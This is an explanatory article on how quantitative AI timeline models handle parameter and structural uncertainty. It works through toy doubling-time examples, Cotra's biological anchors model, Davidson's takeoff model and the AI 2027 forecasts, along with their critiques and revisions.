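# Structural and Parameter Uncertainty in Quantitative AI Timeline Models

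## What are parameter uncertainty and structural uncertainty?

An AI timeline model is a set of equations that turns assumptions about progress in artificial intelligence into a probability distribution over the date of some milestone. The assumptions cover matters like how fast companies add computing power, how fast their algorithms improve, and how capable a system must be to count as reaching the milestone. Parameter uncertainty is doubt about the numbers in the equations, taking the equations themselves as given. Structural uncertainty is doubt about which quantities belong in the equations, how they connect, and what shape growth takes. Modellers usually deal with parameter uncertainty by running the equations many times with different numbers. Critics object that this leaves out structural uncertainty and so makes the published distributions too narrow, even when they span decades.

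### Milestones and how to read their dates

AI timeline forecasts differ in the milestone they predict. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review that language models drafted and researchers checked, traces the term "transformative AI" to Holden Karnofsky, who meant AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. More recent models forecast narrower milestones. The model published with AI 2027, the AI Futures Project's April 2025 scenario, forecasts the arrival of a "superhuman coder", which titotal's *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* describes as an AI that does an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply as a human. The group's later work forecasts an "automated coder". The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines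 this milestone as the point where an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. Superintelligence is a later milestone, which the group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines as AI whose lead over the best humans is twice as large as the best humans' lead over the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks.

The usual summary of a distribution is its median and an interval around it. In December 2025, Eli Lifland, one of the group's forecasters, gave 2027.5, 2032.5 and 2085 as his 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles. The 50th percentile is the median, so he saw a 50% chance of arrival before mid-2032. The other two bound his 80% interval, with a 10% chance of an earlier date and a 10% chance of a later one or none at all. The interval extends five years below the median and more than fifty above it, so the median alone would give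 a poor idea of his view.

These figures are not raw model output either. With Lifland's inputs the model gave a median of late 2030, and he moved it back, mainly because the model might contain mistakes nobody had found and because a shortage of training data might slow progress. Such a change is an out-of-model adjustment: the forecaster alters the output by judgement, for factors that the model leaves out. (The dates have moved since. By the spring of 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, Lifland's colleague, had brought his own median for the automated coder forward from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland had shifted by a similar amount.)

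### What goes into the equations

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train an AI system. For leading systems, it has grown roughly four- to sixfold a year since 2010, according to estimates collected by Sarma and colleagues. Effective compute adjusts this number for better algorithms, which get the same result from fewer operations. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) presents a small model that Thomas Kwa built at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. It uses a simple version of effective compute, which is compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. In the model, compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and algorithmic efficiency grows fivefold a year at the start of 2026, so effective compute initially grows about 13-fold a year.

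Time horizon measures an AI system's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%, where length is the time a skilled human needs. A system with an 80% time horizon of one hour completes 80% of the test tasks that take a skilled human an hour. Sarma and colleagues give a doubling time for the horizon of about seven months from 2019 to 2025, with signs of a faster pace towards the end. The AI Futures Project uses time horizon to set the amount of effective compute that an automated coder would need.

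### A toy model

Suppose the best AI systems have a time horizon of 1 hour (a round number that is already out of date), and the milestone arrives when the horizon reaches 1,000 hours, about half a year of full-time work. Ten doublings turn 1 hour into 1,024, so the milestone is about ten doublings away. If every doubling takes the same time *T*, the wait is 10*T*. The modeller does not know *T* but is confident that it lies between 4 and 8 months, which puts the wait between 40 and 80 months.

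Monte Carlo sampling turns that range into a distribution. A computer picks a random value of *T*, say 5.2 months, calculates the wait, 52 months, and stores it. It repeats this thousands of times and sorts the results. If all values between 4 and 8 months are equally likely, the modeller can report a median of about 60 months and an 80% interval of 44 to 76 months, with a tenth of the results below the interval and a tenth above it.

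Sampling becomes useful when several numbers are uncertain at once, since the calculation doesn't need a computer when only one is. If the threshold also varies, so that the milestone takes 9 to 11 doublings, the most extreme waits become 36 and 88 months. The 80% interval still runs from about 44 to 76 months, because few draws pair a slow doubling time with a high threshold. Adding an uncertain input can therefore leave the published interval almost unchanged.

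Real models work the same way with more inputs. Kwa's model has eight parameters. He gave the uncertain ones triangular distributions, which give more probability to the middle of each range, and plotted 40 sampled trajectories. The median date at which AI does more than 99% of AI research and development work was in 2032.

So far the toy model has had one equation. Now let each doubling take 10% less time than the one before, which is the rule that titotal found in part of the AI 2027 model. Growth whose doubling time shrinks as it proceeds is called superexponential. If *s* is the share by which each doubling shortens, *n* doublings take

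*T* × (1 − (1 − *s*)ⁿ) / *s*

With *s* at 0.1 and *n* at 10, this comes to about 6.5*T*, or 26 to 52 months. As *n* grows without limit, the total approaches *T*/*s*, here 10*T*, so this equation goes to infinity by the time the constant-doubling equation reaches 1,000 hours.

A logistic equation instead produces an S-shaped curve, in which growth starts out exponential and then levels off. If it levels off at 500 hours, the horizon never reaches the 1,000-hour milestone.

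| Equation | *T* at the start: 4 months | 6 months | 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every doubling takes the same time | 40 months | 60 months | 80 months |
| Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | 26 months | 39 months | 52 months |
| Growth levels off at 500 hours | never | never | never |

In the table, parameter uncertainty is doubt about which column, or value of *T*, is right, and structural uncertainty is doubt about which row, or model structure, is right. Sampling *T* varies the value within a single row, so the resulting dates form a conditional distribution, meaning the distribution that one model gives if its structure is correct.

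A modeller who assumes constant doubling times can reproduce the superexponential row by widening the range, since doubling times of 2.6 to 5.2 months would also give 26 to 52 months. No range of doubling times can reproduce the "never" result, because every constant doubling time, however long, leads to a finite date. Early data would not show which curve is right. After five doubling times, the exponential is at 32 hours and the levelling curve at about 30, a difference that measurement noise could easily hide.

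Growth shape is only one of the structural choices in a real model. In all 40 of Kwa's trajectories, AI approaches full automation of research without reaching it, and progress on the tasks it has taken over cannot make up for slow progress on the rest. All 40 also combine labour and compute with a Cobb-Douglas function, which raises each to a power and multiplies the results. Kwa stated these choices openly and called several of them deliberately conservative. He also left out time horizon because he considers it too poorly defined to rely on as heavily as other modellers do.

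That last decision, about which quantities matter, is disputed. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from data on work inside OpenAI and Google that benchmark time horizons greatly overstate the length of real research tasks that AI can manage. If he is right, the toy model's horizon could pass 1,000 hours on the benchmark while the milestone it stands for was still years away. A wider range for *T* would not cover that error, because the model would be wrong about how the benchmark relates to the milestone.

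Some of the things a model holds fixed are parameters rather than structure. For example, Kwa used a single value for annual compute growth, 2.6-fold, so uncertainty about that growth rate adds nothing to the spread of dates. A reader has to know which parameters varied, as well as which equations the modeller used, to tell what a distribution covers.

### The boundary moves

Whether something counts as structural or parameter uncertainty depends on how the modeller writes the equations. The formula with *s* covers both structures in the toy model, constant and shrinking doubling times. Doubling times are constant at *s* = 0 (the formula's limiting case) and shrink when *s* is above 0, which makes growth superexponential. A modeller who uses this formula can treat the choice between structures as uncertainty about a parameter, drawing *s* at random along with *T*. With *s* anywhere from 0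 to 0.1, the waits now run from 26 to 80 months.

The AI Futures Model takes this approach, and its users can choose an exponential, superexponential or subexponential trend. Kwa reports that the parameter that sets this trend could by itself move the date of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

But the wider family still leaves out some possible trajectories. If *s* is negative, so that each doubling takes 10% longer than the last, ten doublings take 64 to 127 months. The horizon still eventually reaches 1,000 hours, as it does for every value of *s*, so the family excludes the plateau at 500 hours. The modeller could include the plateau by adding a parameter for the height of a ceiling, but that would still leave out progress that stalls and later restarts, or a breakthrough that lifts the horizon tenfold in a month. Each extension also needs a range for its new parameter, and there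 may be little evidence for setting one, as with a ceiling that no one has observed and that may not exist.

### Chance and vague milestones

Chance in the process itself is another source of doubt, and it is easy to confuse with parameter and structural uncertainty. Even with the right equation and the right doubling time *T*, a modeller would miss the exact month, because experiments fail and product launches slip. Suppose the average doubling takes 6 months and each one varies around that independently, with a standard deviation of 1 month. Over ten doublings, the short and long ones partly cancel, and the 80% interval is only about 56 to 64 months. But an error of 1 month in *T* recurs in every doubling and shifts the date by 10 months.

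The other is vagueness about the milestone. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi describes timelines as the expected wait for various transformational milestones and warns that different people have different ones in mind. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for full automation of labour. Sarma and colleagues also distinguish when a capability first exists from when it is deployed and when it affects society. Someone who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be correct. Better equations would not make their forecasts agree, because the forecasts are about different events.

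### The criticism of the published distributions

Critics argue that the models' distributions are too narrow, however wide they look, because each depends on equations that may be wrong. The computational physicist titotal makes this argument against AI 2027. titotal drew six curves that arguably fit the same data but lead to dates from within a year to never, and calls the scenario's broad spreads "still severe underestimates of the uncertainty involved". Froolow, a modeller from health economics, has made a similar complaint about models of AI risk in general. He thinks the people who build them refine the numbers but seldom examine the structure.

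The AI 2027 model used more than one growth shape. According to titotal, its forecasters put roughly 40% of their probability on an exponential curve and roughly 40% on a superexponential one. A distribution like this, which assigns weights to several models and pools their conditional distributions, is called a mixture. It answers part of the complaint, but a critic can still dispute the weights and the exclusion of other shapes. In the toy model, even a modest weight on the plateau can change the published result. If that weight exceeds 10%, the 80% interval has no upper end, because more than a tenth of the probability is on "never".

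Forecasters who adjust their model's output by hand also concede that the model leaves out some uncertainty. Lifland, for example, moved his 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085. In METR's note, Kwa instead states the structural uncertainty as a condition. He thinks that any reasonable model will put the arrival of superhuman AI researchers before 2036 "unless AI progress hits a wall or is deliberately slowed". His sampled dates do not account for either exception.

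Whether leaving out structural uncertainty makes a distribution too narrow depends partly on how widely each model spreads its dates and how far the models disagree, since both affect the variance of a mixture of the models. Forecasters can also test whether their intervals are too narrow by measuring coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside them. With good coverage, 90% intervals contain about 90% of outcomes. Each milestone arrives only once, so testing coverage requires many forecasts whose outcomes are already known.

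## How do compute-based models turn wide ranges into dates?

Compute-based models estimate how much training compute a milestone requires, and then when a developer could afford it. The best-known example is *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a draft report that Ajeya Cotra released in 2020 while at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. Cotra estimated the year when an AI project could afford to train a transformative model, meaning a single model whose copies would together amount to transformative AI (TAI). In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, she described the threshold for TAI as an economy that doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25.

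She also told Filan that her estimate of the compute requirement spans about 22 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). The resulting range of dates looks narrow by comparison, with a 10% chance of arrival by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052.

### Six guesses at the requirement

Because nobody knew how much compute a transformative model would need, Cotra took the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and estimated how much computation went into producing it. She started from her colleague Joe Carlsmith's central estimate that the brain performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. This estimate is based on the assumptions that most of the brain's computation happens at the synapses, the connections between neurons, and that each synapse fires about once a second, performing one to ten operations each time. Cotra then assumed that a transformative model would be ten times as large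 as the brain, because human designs tend to be less efficient than natural ones.

The computation that "trained" the brain could mean one person's childhood or the whole of animal evolution. Cotra used six interpretations, which she called anchors, and gave each a weight. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI trends, lists them in a 2022 summary of the report:

| Anchor | What training a transformative model would take | Median requirement | Weight |
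|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The computation in one human brain from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ FLOP | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network that gets feedback after 1 to 1,000 seconds | 10³² FLOP | 15% |
| Genome | A network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ FLOP | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP | 30% |
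| Neural network, long horizon | Feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ FLOP | 20% |
| Evolution | The computation in all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ FLOP | 10% |
| None of these | Much more than any anchor implies | no estimate | 10% |

The neural network anchors differ in their effective horizon length, which is roughly how much data a system has to process before it is clear whether a change to it helped or hurt. (The times in the table are "subjective" seconds and days, the time a human would need to take in the same data.) The horizon is about one sentence for answering a true-or-false question about a sentence, but it might be months for running a research project, and each lesson then takes more compute. Cotra considered this the largest source of uncertainty in the model. Karnofsky reports in *Forecasting transformative AI* that technical reviewers also found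 it the most contentious part, since many long tasks break down into short ones. For example, a system that has learnt to write a good next sentence can write an essay without practising on whole essays.

The first and last anchors in the table are cruder. For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed about 10²¹ ancestors alive at any time, each computing as much as a nematode worm. She gave the lifetime anchor little weight, partly because it implied a substantial chance that a training run the size of the one for AlphaStar, a program that played a video game, would have been enough.

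The anchors together have a weight of 90%. Cotra kept the other 10% for the possibility that all of them are far too low.

### From a requirement to a year

Three trends then determine when someone can afford each requirement. In Epoch AI's summary, the price of computation halves about every 2.5 years, until it has fallen by six orders of magnitude. Spending on the largest training run doubles every two years from 2025, up to 1% of the largest economy's GDP. Algorithms double in efficiency every two to three years, up to a cap that depends on the anchor. Multiplied together, these rates make affordable effective compute grow about 2.5-fold a year, or 0.4 orders of magnitude. (Cotra expected faster growth before 2025.)

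The model combines this path with the weighted distribution of requirements and gives a probability of about 8% that transformative AI arrives before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. Cotra rounded her median to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision, and other summaries of the model give 2053 or 2055.

The 10% she held back mainly affects the late end of the distribution. If it all falls after 2100, removing it and rescaling the rest would raise the probability by 2100 from 78% to 87% but bring the median forward by only about three years.

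### What the sampling covers

The anchors are rival accounts of what the requirement depends on, so weighting them partly addresses structural uncertainty. The distribution of requirements is a mixture in the sense of the previous section. *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors* quotes an April 2020 review in which David Roodman directed his main criticism at this "ecumenical" approach. The document also raises the alternative of treating the anchors as separate measurements of one quantity and averaging them, weighting each by its precision.

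Whether estimates are treated as rival hypotheses or as independent measurements of the same thing has a large effect on the spread. Take two estimates, 10³² and 10³⁷ FLOP, each with a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude. Treating them as equally weighted rival hypotheses gives a distribution with a standard deviation of 3.2 orders of magnitude. Treating them as independent measurements gives a standard deviation of 1.4 orders, with the distribution centred between the two estimates, where neither puts much probability. Cotra's wider version seems the better choice here, because a childhood and the history of evolution are not measurements of the same thing.

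She was less generous with the trends. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, objected that she had modelled core variables such as the halving time of compute prices as single values, which made the model overconfident. Karnofsky's summary states that the model covers uncertainty in all of its parameters, but Hobbhahn's description fits better with an analysis by Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute, which treats the doubling time of spending as a point estimate. Hadshar and her colleagues kept Cotra's structure and replaced her figures for hardware, spending and algorithms with the median forecasts of 80 superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. The probability of transformative AI by 2100 fell from 78% to 60%. (Some of the replacements had already proved inaccurate by 2023, although the superforecasters had made them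 two years after Cotra made hers.)

All the anchors share some assumptions. One is that compute is the only constraint, so no project is delayed by a lack of training data or of a way to set up practice on the tasks that matter. Cotra did discuss breakthroughs that would make an impossible training run feasible, but the anchors assume that algorithms improve steadily. They also assume that AI does not speed up the research that produces better AI. Cotra told Filan that a shortage of data could delay transformative AI and that a collection of specialised systems could bring it about sooner. When he asked whether such errors outside the model were larger or smaller than the uncertainty inside it, she judged them smaller, and pointed to the 22 orders of magnitude.

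### Why 22 orders of magnitude become a few decades

Exponential growth covers orders of magnitude at a constant speed. If effective compute starts at *C* and grows by *g* orders of magnitude a year, it reaches a requirement *R* after

log₁₀(*R*/*C*) / *g* years

If the true requirement is *k* orders of magnitude higher than the estimate, the numerator grows by *k* and the date moves *k*/*g* years later. An error of three orders of magnitude, a factor of 1,000, shifts the date by 6 years when *g* is 0.5 and by 2.5 years when *g* is 1.2.

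Current growth is close to the higher of these rates. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Alexander, 2026) uses Epoch AI's data to estimate that effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year. *Takeoff speeds update* (2025), a revision of a later compute-based model, uses about 12-fold, also from Epoch AI. The table converts these rates, and the 2.5-fold growth in Cotra's long-run inputs, into years.

| Growth of effective compute | Orders of magnitude a year | Years for an error of 3 orders | Years for all 22 orders |
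|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold a year | 0.40 | 7.5 | 55 |
| 10.7-fold a year | 1.03 | 2.9 | 21 |
| 12-fold a year | 1.08 | 2.8 | 20 |

Cotra's 10²²-fold range for the compute requirement therefore corresponds to about half a century of growth at her own rate and about two decades at the recent rate. That range of dates is wide, but much narrower than one might expect from the size of that factor.

An error in *g*, by contrast, stretches or shrinks the whole wait. In 2020 the most advanced model, GPT-3, had taken about 10²³ FLOP to train, 11.5 orders of magnitude short of the medium-horizon anchor. At 0.4 orders a year, closing that gap takes 29 years, until 2049, which is very near Cotra's median. At 1.03 orders a year, it takes 11 years, until 2031. Cotra would have had to lower the requirement by seven orders of magnitude to move the date that far through the requirement alone. So the growth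 rate, which she kept fixed, could matter as much as a third of the range of requirements she considered. Sampling it would have widened the distribution and put more probability on early dates.

The formula holds only while growth is steady. Cotra's trends slow as they approach their caps, so the last orders of magnitude take more years than the first. This is one reason her distribution has a long tail after 2050.

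### Which inputs proved wrong

Alexander compared the inputs with data up to 2025 and found Cotra close on spending and on the price of compute. She had left out the growing length of training runs, a smaller omission. The large error was in algorithms, which she expected to become about 30% more efficient each year. In Epoch AI's data they became three times as efficient. *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, Epoch AI's own review of its year, gives the same threefold figure for the yearly fall in the cost of developing a model. (Alexander puts Cotra's expected growth in total effective compute at 3.6-fold a year, above the 2.5-fold that her long-run inputs imply. The faster growth she expected before 2025 may account for the difference.)

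Cotra's figure came mainly from a 2020 paper by Hernandez and Brown, which measured how much compute successive image classifiers needed to match AlexNet, a classifier from 2012. By 2019 the requirement had fallen 44-fold, halving about every 16 months. Cotra lengthened this halving time to between two and three years because she thought progress would be slower on a broad capability than on a narrow benchmark that many researchers were trying to beat. Later research found the opposite pattern, with algorithms improving much faster at the frontier than on a task as easy as matching AlexNet.

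Cotra's adjustment accounted for the smaller part of the error. The paper's trend, a halving every 16 months, is a gain of about 68% a year, so her estimate would have been far too low even without the adjustment. The larger problem was using image classification as a proxy, and even a wider range around the paper's estimate might not have included the true value. Cotra acknowledged that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main component of the model.

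The compute requirement is harder to check, because nobody has trained a transformative model, but the lowest anchor, the lifetime anchor, can be roughly tested. Its median is 10²⁸ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. The first model in Epoch AI's dataset with an estimated training compute above 10²⁶ FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, from February 2025. If algorithms had become three times as efficient every year since 2020, that compute was equivalent to more than 10²⁸ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. Grok-3 was not transformative. This counts against the lifetime anchor, which has a weight of 5%, but is little evidence about the others.

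A 2026 comment by David Schneider-Joseph, which Alexander passed on in *Open Thread 422*, points to a problem with counting algorithmic progress from 2020, as the model does. Cotra had estimated how far AI lagged behind the brain from comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Most of these comparisons had little to do with the state of machine learning in 2020 and would have produced much the same figure in another year. If the figure really described the algorithms of five years earlier or later, the compute requirement would be off by 2.4 orders of magnitude, assuming algorithms improve threefold each year.

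Alexander doubts that the choice of anchors mattered much, because the high and low ones roughly cancel. He argues that using only the most plausible anchor, a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days, would give almost the same dates. The medium-horizon calculation above supports this for the median date, but the width of the range does depend on the outer anchors.

### Cotra's own revisions

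When Cotra released her report, she warned in *Draft report on AI timelines* that she had concentrated on the framework's structure and that the numbers were "very much in flux". In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (August 2022), she recalled her original position as roughly a 15% chance by 2036 and a median of about 2050, close to what she believed all things considered. She then moved her median to 2040.

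Better data on algorithms apparently did not drive the change. A reader's comment in *Mis-estimating one parameter can ruin the whole project*, a discussion of Alexander's essay, counts about five changes in the update, none of which simply raised the rate of algorithmic progress. The commenter infers that a reasonable version of the 2020 model could have given earlier dates in several ways. If so, her distribution reflected one of many defensible sets of choices, and readers could not easily see how much the others would have shifted it.

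### Adding feedback from AI to research

Tom Davidson changed the structure in a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy. In his model, AI takes over more tasks as effective compute grows. This speeds up research on chips and algorithms, as well as economic growth, which pays for larger training runs. If AI automates half of the tasks in research, people can concentrate on the other half, so output at least doubles. Output can rise up to eightfold if AI does its share in large quantities, but the tasks left to people limit the gain. The gain is between 1.2-fold and twofold with 20% of tasks automated, and between fourfold and sixtyfold with 75%.

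In the model, progress also depends on investment. Each doubling of cumulative spending on hardware research yields about five doublings of compute per dollar, and each doubling of spending on software research yields about 1.25 doublings of algorithmic efficiency. Cotra instead extended the past trend in prices.

Davidson focused on the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them. His best guess was that the latter would need four orders of magnitude more effective compute. He divided this by growth of 0.5 orders a year, as in the *k*/*g* rule, to get eight years. When he modelled investment in more detail but still left out automation, the estimate rose to 12 years. Including the feedback from automation cut it to five.

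The effect on the overall date was smaller. With Cotra's distribution of requirements, Davidson's model gave a median of 2043, against 2053 for hers. He attributed about six years of the shift to AI systems speeding up progress before full automation, and about two to faster growth in spending. The shift would probably be larger if both models forecast the same milestone, since Davidson's, automation of all cognitive tasks, is a higher bar than Cotra's. Even so, adding one mechanism that Cotra's model omitted moved the median by at least five years, and sampling from her distribution of requirements could not have revealed this effect.

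Davidson's Monte Carlo simulation gave an 80% interval of 0.8 to 12.5 years for the period from 20% to full automation. He widened this by judgement to between 0.3 and 20 years because the model ignored some kinds of abrupt progress and several delays in training and deploying AI. The model also kept Cotra's central assumption that some amount of compute would have been enough with 2020 algorithms, and that better algorithms only reduce that amount. Trent Kannegieter rejects this assumption and argues for later dates than Davidson's. He thinks AI is still a major breakthrough or two away from abstract reasoning, and that scaling up existing language models is unlikely to produce those breakthroughs.

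*Takeoff speeds update* puts newer numbers into Davidson's model without changing its main equations. It starts from the interactive version, which gave 2040 for full automation of the economy, and changes two inputs. It raises the growth of effective compute from about 2.5-fold to 12-fold a year and lowers the compute requirement from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP (measured with 2022 algorithms). The lower requirement rests on a guess that AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research.

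| | Requirement of 10³⁶ FLOP | Requirement of 2 × 10³² FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| **Original growth rates** | 2040 | 2032 |
| **Epoch AI's growth rates** | late 2034 | late 2028 |

The *k*/*g* rule roughly reproduces the top row. The two requirements are 3.7 orders of magnitude apart, so at 0.4 orders a year the rule predicts a gap of nine years, and the model gives eight. In the bottom row the rule predicts 3.4 years, but the model gives about six. This is probably because the model limits the share of the world's AI chips that one training run can use, so the initial 12-fold growth cannot last.

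*Takeoff speeds update* allows for a slowdown in growth and estimates a date of about 2030, with 2026 in its aggressive scenario and 2035 in its conservative one. Alexander cites a recalculation with Epoch AI's numbers that also gives 2030, and concludes that misjudging one parameter can ruin a forecast. The table only partly supports this conclusion, because faster growth alone brings the date to 2034. The rest of the change comes from the lower requirement, for which the evidence is much weaker. Neither correction changes the assumption that algorithmic gains multiply the value of compute, and *Takeoff speeds update* cautions that the two may combine in some other way.

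### Paradigm shifts

Eliezer Yudkowsky objected to the whole approach in his essay "Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines". As Alexander summarises the argument, Yudkowsky distrusted the anchors and also expected a shift in methods that no measure of algorithmic efficiency could capture. An engineer could build an aeroplane in 1920 but not in 1900, and it would make little sense to call that difference a fall in the price of flight. If AI develops in this way, the distance to the milestone cannot be measured in compute, so a wider range for *k* or *g* would not help.

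Yudkowsky thought this pointed to earlier dates. If existing methods would not succeed until the 2050s, researchers would have decades to find better ones, so transformative AI would probably come sooner. Kannegieter's argument starts from a similar point but leads to later dates, which shows that the possibility of a paradigm shift does not by itself determine whether a forecast should move earlier or later.

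Alexander concluded in early 2026 that no such shift had happened. Progress had come from more compute and steadily better algorithms, much as Cotra assumed, and Yudkowsky had been right about the direction of her error, though not for the reason he gave. *Contra Alexander's half-defence of bio anchors* (2026) disputes this, citing test-time compute, the extra computation that newer models perform while working out an answer. Training GPT-5 probably took less than ten times as much compute as training GPT-4, whereas earlier generations had each brought about a hundredfold increase. Progress sped up anyway, and a model that counts only training compute leaves out the cause.

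One commenter there replied that test-time compute had provided about two years of progress almost free, but soon becomes too expensive to change the long-run trend. If so, the model can represent it as a one-off gain, worth about two orders of magnitude at recent growth rates. The model would then have been missing a large term, but the framework would still be usable. A technique that kept improving without more training compute would be much harder to fit in.

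The same essay also objects more generally to averaging guesses. Suppose an estimate is the product of five numbers, each off by a factor of two in a random direction. The errors partly cancel, and the result is typically off by a factor of between four and five. This works only if each number has some connection to the truth. The essay treats the nematodes in the evolution anchor as a sign that this connection was missing, and questions whether pooling such anchors can restore it. This criticism goes too far when applied to the median, which barely depends on the nematodes, but it is stronger against the published interval, because the outer anchors help set its width.

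### Bounds instead of a best guess

In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky accepted most of the objections to the method. He doubted that anyone would build transformative AI by the brute-force training that Cotra modelled, and he could easily imagine it arriving much earlier or later for reasons outside the model. He contrasted her model with climate models, which try to include every major influence on temperature, whereas hers leaves out factors that are already identifiable and almost certain to matter.

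He defended it as a way of limiting which probabilities a reasonable person can hold. By 2060, on the model's trends, developers could afford almost any training run that someone might think necessary, and they would have had 40 years to solve the other problems. Someone who gave transformative AI less than a 25% chance by then would need to explain what was still holding it up. Karnofsky combined the model with informal reasoning of this kind to set his own probabilities and the limits of what he could sympathise with:

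| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's probability | Range he could sympathise with |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | at least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | about 67% | 33% to 90% |

These ranges are a better guide to structural doubt than the model's own percentiles because they allow for people who reject parts of its structure. But they draw on the same inputs. Karnofsky's upper limit on the probability for 2036 depended partly on the view that compute would still be too scarce by then if long-horizon training were necessary. That is much less clear if effective compute grows at the recent rate instead of Cotra's. Sarma and colleagues now find that the central estimates of compute-based models fall in the 2030s, and Lifland's median for the automated coder, a narrower milestone, was before 2036. Karnofsky's lower limit still looks sensible, but a probability above 50% for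 2036, which he found hard to take seriously, is now an ordinary view among people who build these models.

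## What was fixed and what was varied in the AI 2027 timelines model?

The AI 2027 model of April 2025 measures the distance to its milestones mainly in time horizon, whereas Cotra and Davidson used compute. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) specifies that the superhuman coder must be 30 times as fast as an AI company's best engineer. The company must also be able to run 30 times as many copies of it as it has research engineers, using 5% of its computing budget. The forecast assumes no large catastrophe, deliberate slowdown or major supply disruption, so the possibility of such events does not widen the spread of dates.

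### Two methods

The first method, time-horizon extension, starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% time horizon, which METR had measured at 15 minutes, and extends it until it is long enough for a superhuman coder. The model then adds time for the system to become fast and cheap, and subtracts the lead that companies' internal systems have over their public ones.

| Input | Lifland: median (80% interval) | Jurkovic, where different |
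|---|---|---|
| Starting horizon | 15 minutes (no range) | |
| Horizon a superhuman coder needs | 10 years (1 month to 1,200 years) | 1.5 months (16 hours to 2 years) |
| First doubling time | 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) | |
| Weights on exponential, superexponential and subexponential growth | 45%, 45%, 10% | 50%, 40%, 10% |
| Change in each successive doubling time, if not exponential | 10% shorter or longer (no range) | |
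| Time to become fast and cheap | 4 months (0.5 to 30) | |
| Lead of internal systems | 1.2 months (0.25 to 6) | |
| Speed-up of algorithmic progress once the coder exists | 8.5-fold (2.5 to 40) | 5.5-fold (2 to 20) |

The inputs with ranges follow lognormal distributions, which are bell curves on a logarithmic scale. Lifland's required horizon is therefore as likely to be 120 times too high as 120 times too low. He thought a six-month horizon on real work would be enough, but raised it to ten years because METR's test tasks are tidier than real projects and the people who set the human times were not the best experts. Each run also uses one of the three curves, chosen at random according to the weights.

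Lifland trusted the second method, benchmarks and gaps, more. It starts at the date when AI matches the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks from METR, and adds the gaps that would remain between that system and a superhuman coder, measured in months of progress at the 2024 pace. In Lifland's central estimates, reaching a long enough time horizon takes 18 months. The other six gaps take 24.5 months in total, including 6 for working without ready-made tests and 5.5 for anything the list leaves out. Lifland and Jurkovic drew the gaps with a correlation of 0.7, so a run with one large gap tends to have others. This widens the spread of the total, because the errors cancel less than independent errors would.

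Three professional forecasters from FutureSearch, a forecasting company, also made estimates. The table gives medians and 80% intervals.

| | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-horizon extension | 2027 (2025 to 2039) | 2027 (2025 to 2033) | none |
| Benchmarks and gaps | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2027 (2025 to 2044) | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) |
| After adjustment by judgement | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) | 2028 (2026 to 2040) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

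In the middle row, the forecasters used the same method with different numbers, and their medians are five years apart.

### The superexponential curve

For the superexponential branch, call the first doubling time T₀ and the 10% cut α. The doublings then take T₀, T₀(1 − α), T₀(1 − α)² and so on, which is a geometric series. Multiplying the sum of the first *n* terms by (1 − α) shifts every term one place along. Subtracting the result from the original sum therefore cancels everything except the first term and the one after the last. What remains is α times the total wait *t*, so

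*t* = (T₀/α) × (1 − (1 − α)ⁿ)

This is the toy model's formula with α in place of *s*. titotal solved it for the horizon *H* at time *t*, starting from a horizon of H₀:

*H* = H₀ × (1 − α*t*/T₀)^(−*k*), where *k* = −ln 2 / ln(1 − α)

With α at 0.1, *k* is about 6.6. The bracket shrinks to zero when *t* reaches T₀/α, and the horizon becomes infinite. With T₀ at 4.5 months, this happens after 45 months, around the beginning of 2029. Neither the starting horizon nor the required one affects that date. The equation has no meaning afterwards, and titotal got a complex number when using it to calculate the horizon in 2030.

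Each run stops at the required horizon, before the superexponential curve reaches infinity, but the curve's acceleration still brings the dates forward. The model counts 2,000 working hours in a year, so Lifland's ten-year horizon is 20,000 hours. That is 80,000 times the starting horizon, or 16.3 doublings. These take 73 months at a constant 4.5 months each, and 37 months on the superexponential curve. The next table varies only α and excludes any speed-up of research by AI.

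| Each doubling compared with the last | Months to a 10-year horizon | Months to an infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 10% longer | 168 | never |
| The same | 73 | never |
| 5% shorter | 51 | 90 |
| 10% shorter | 37 | 45 |
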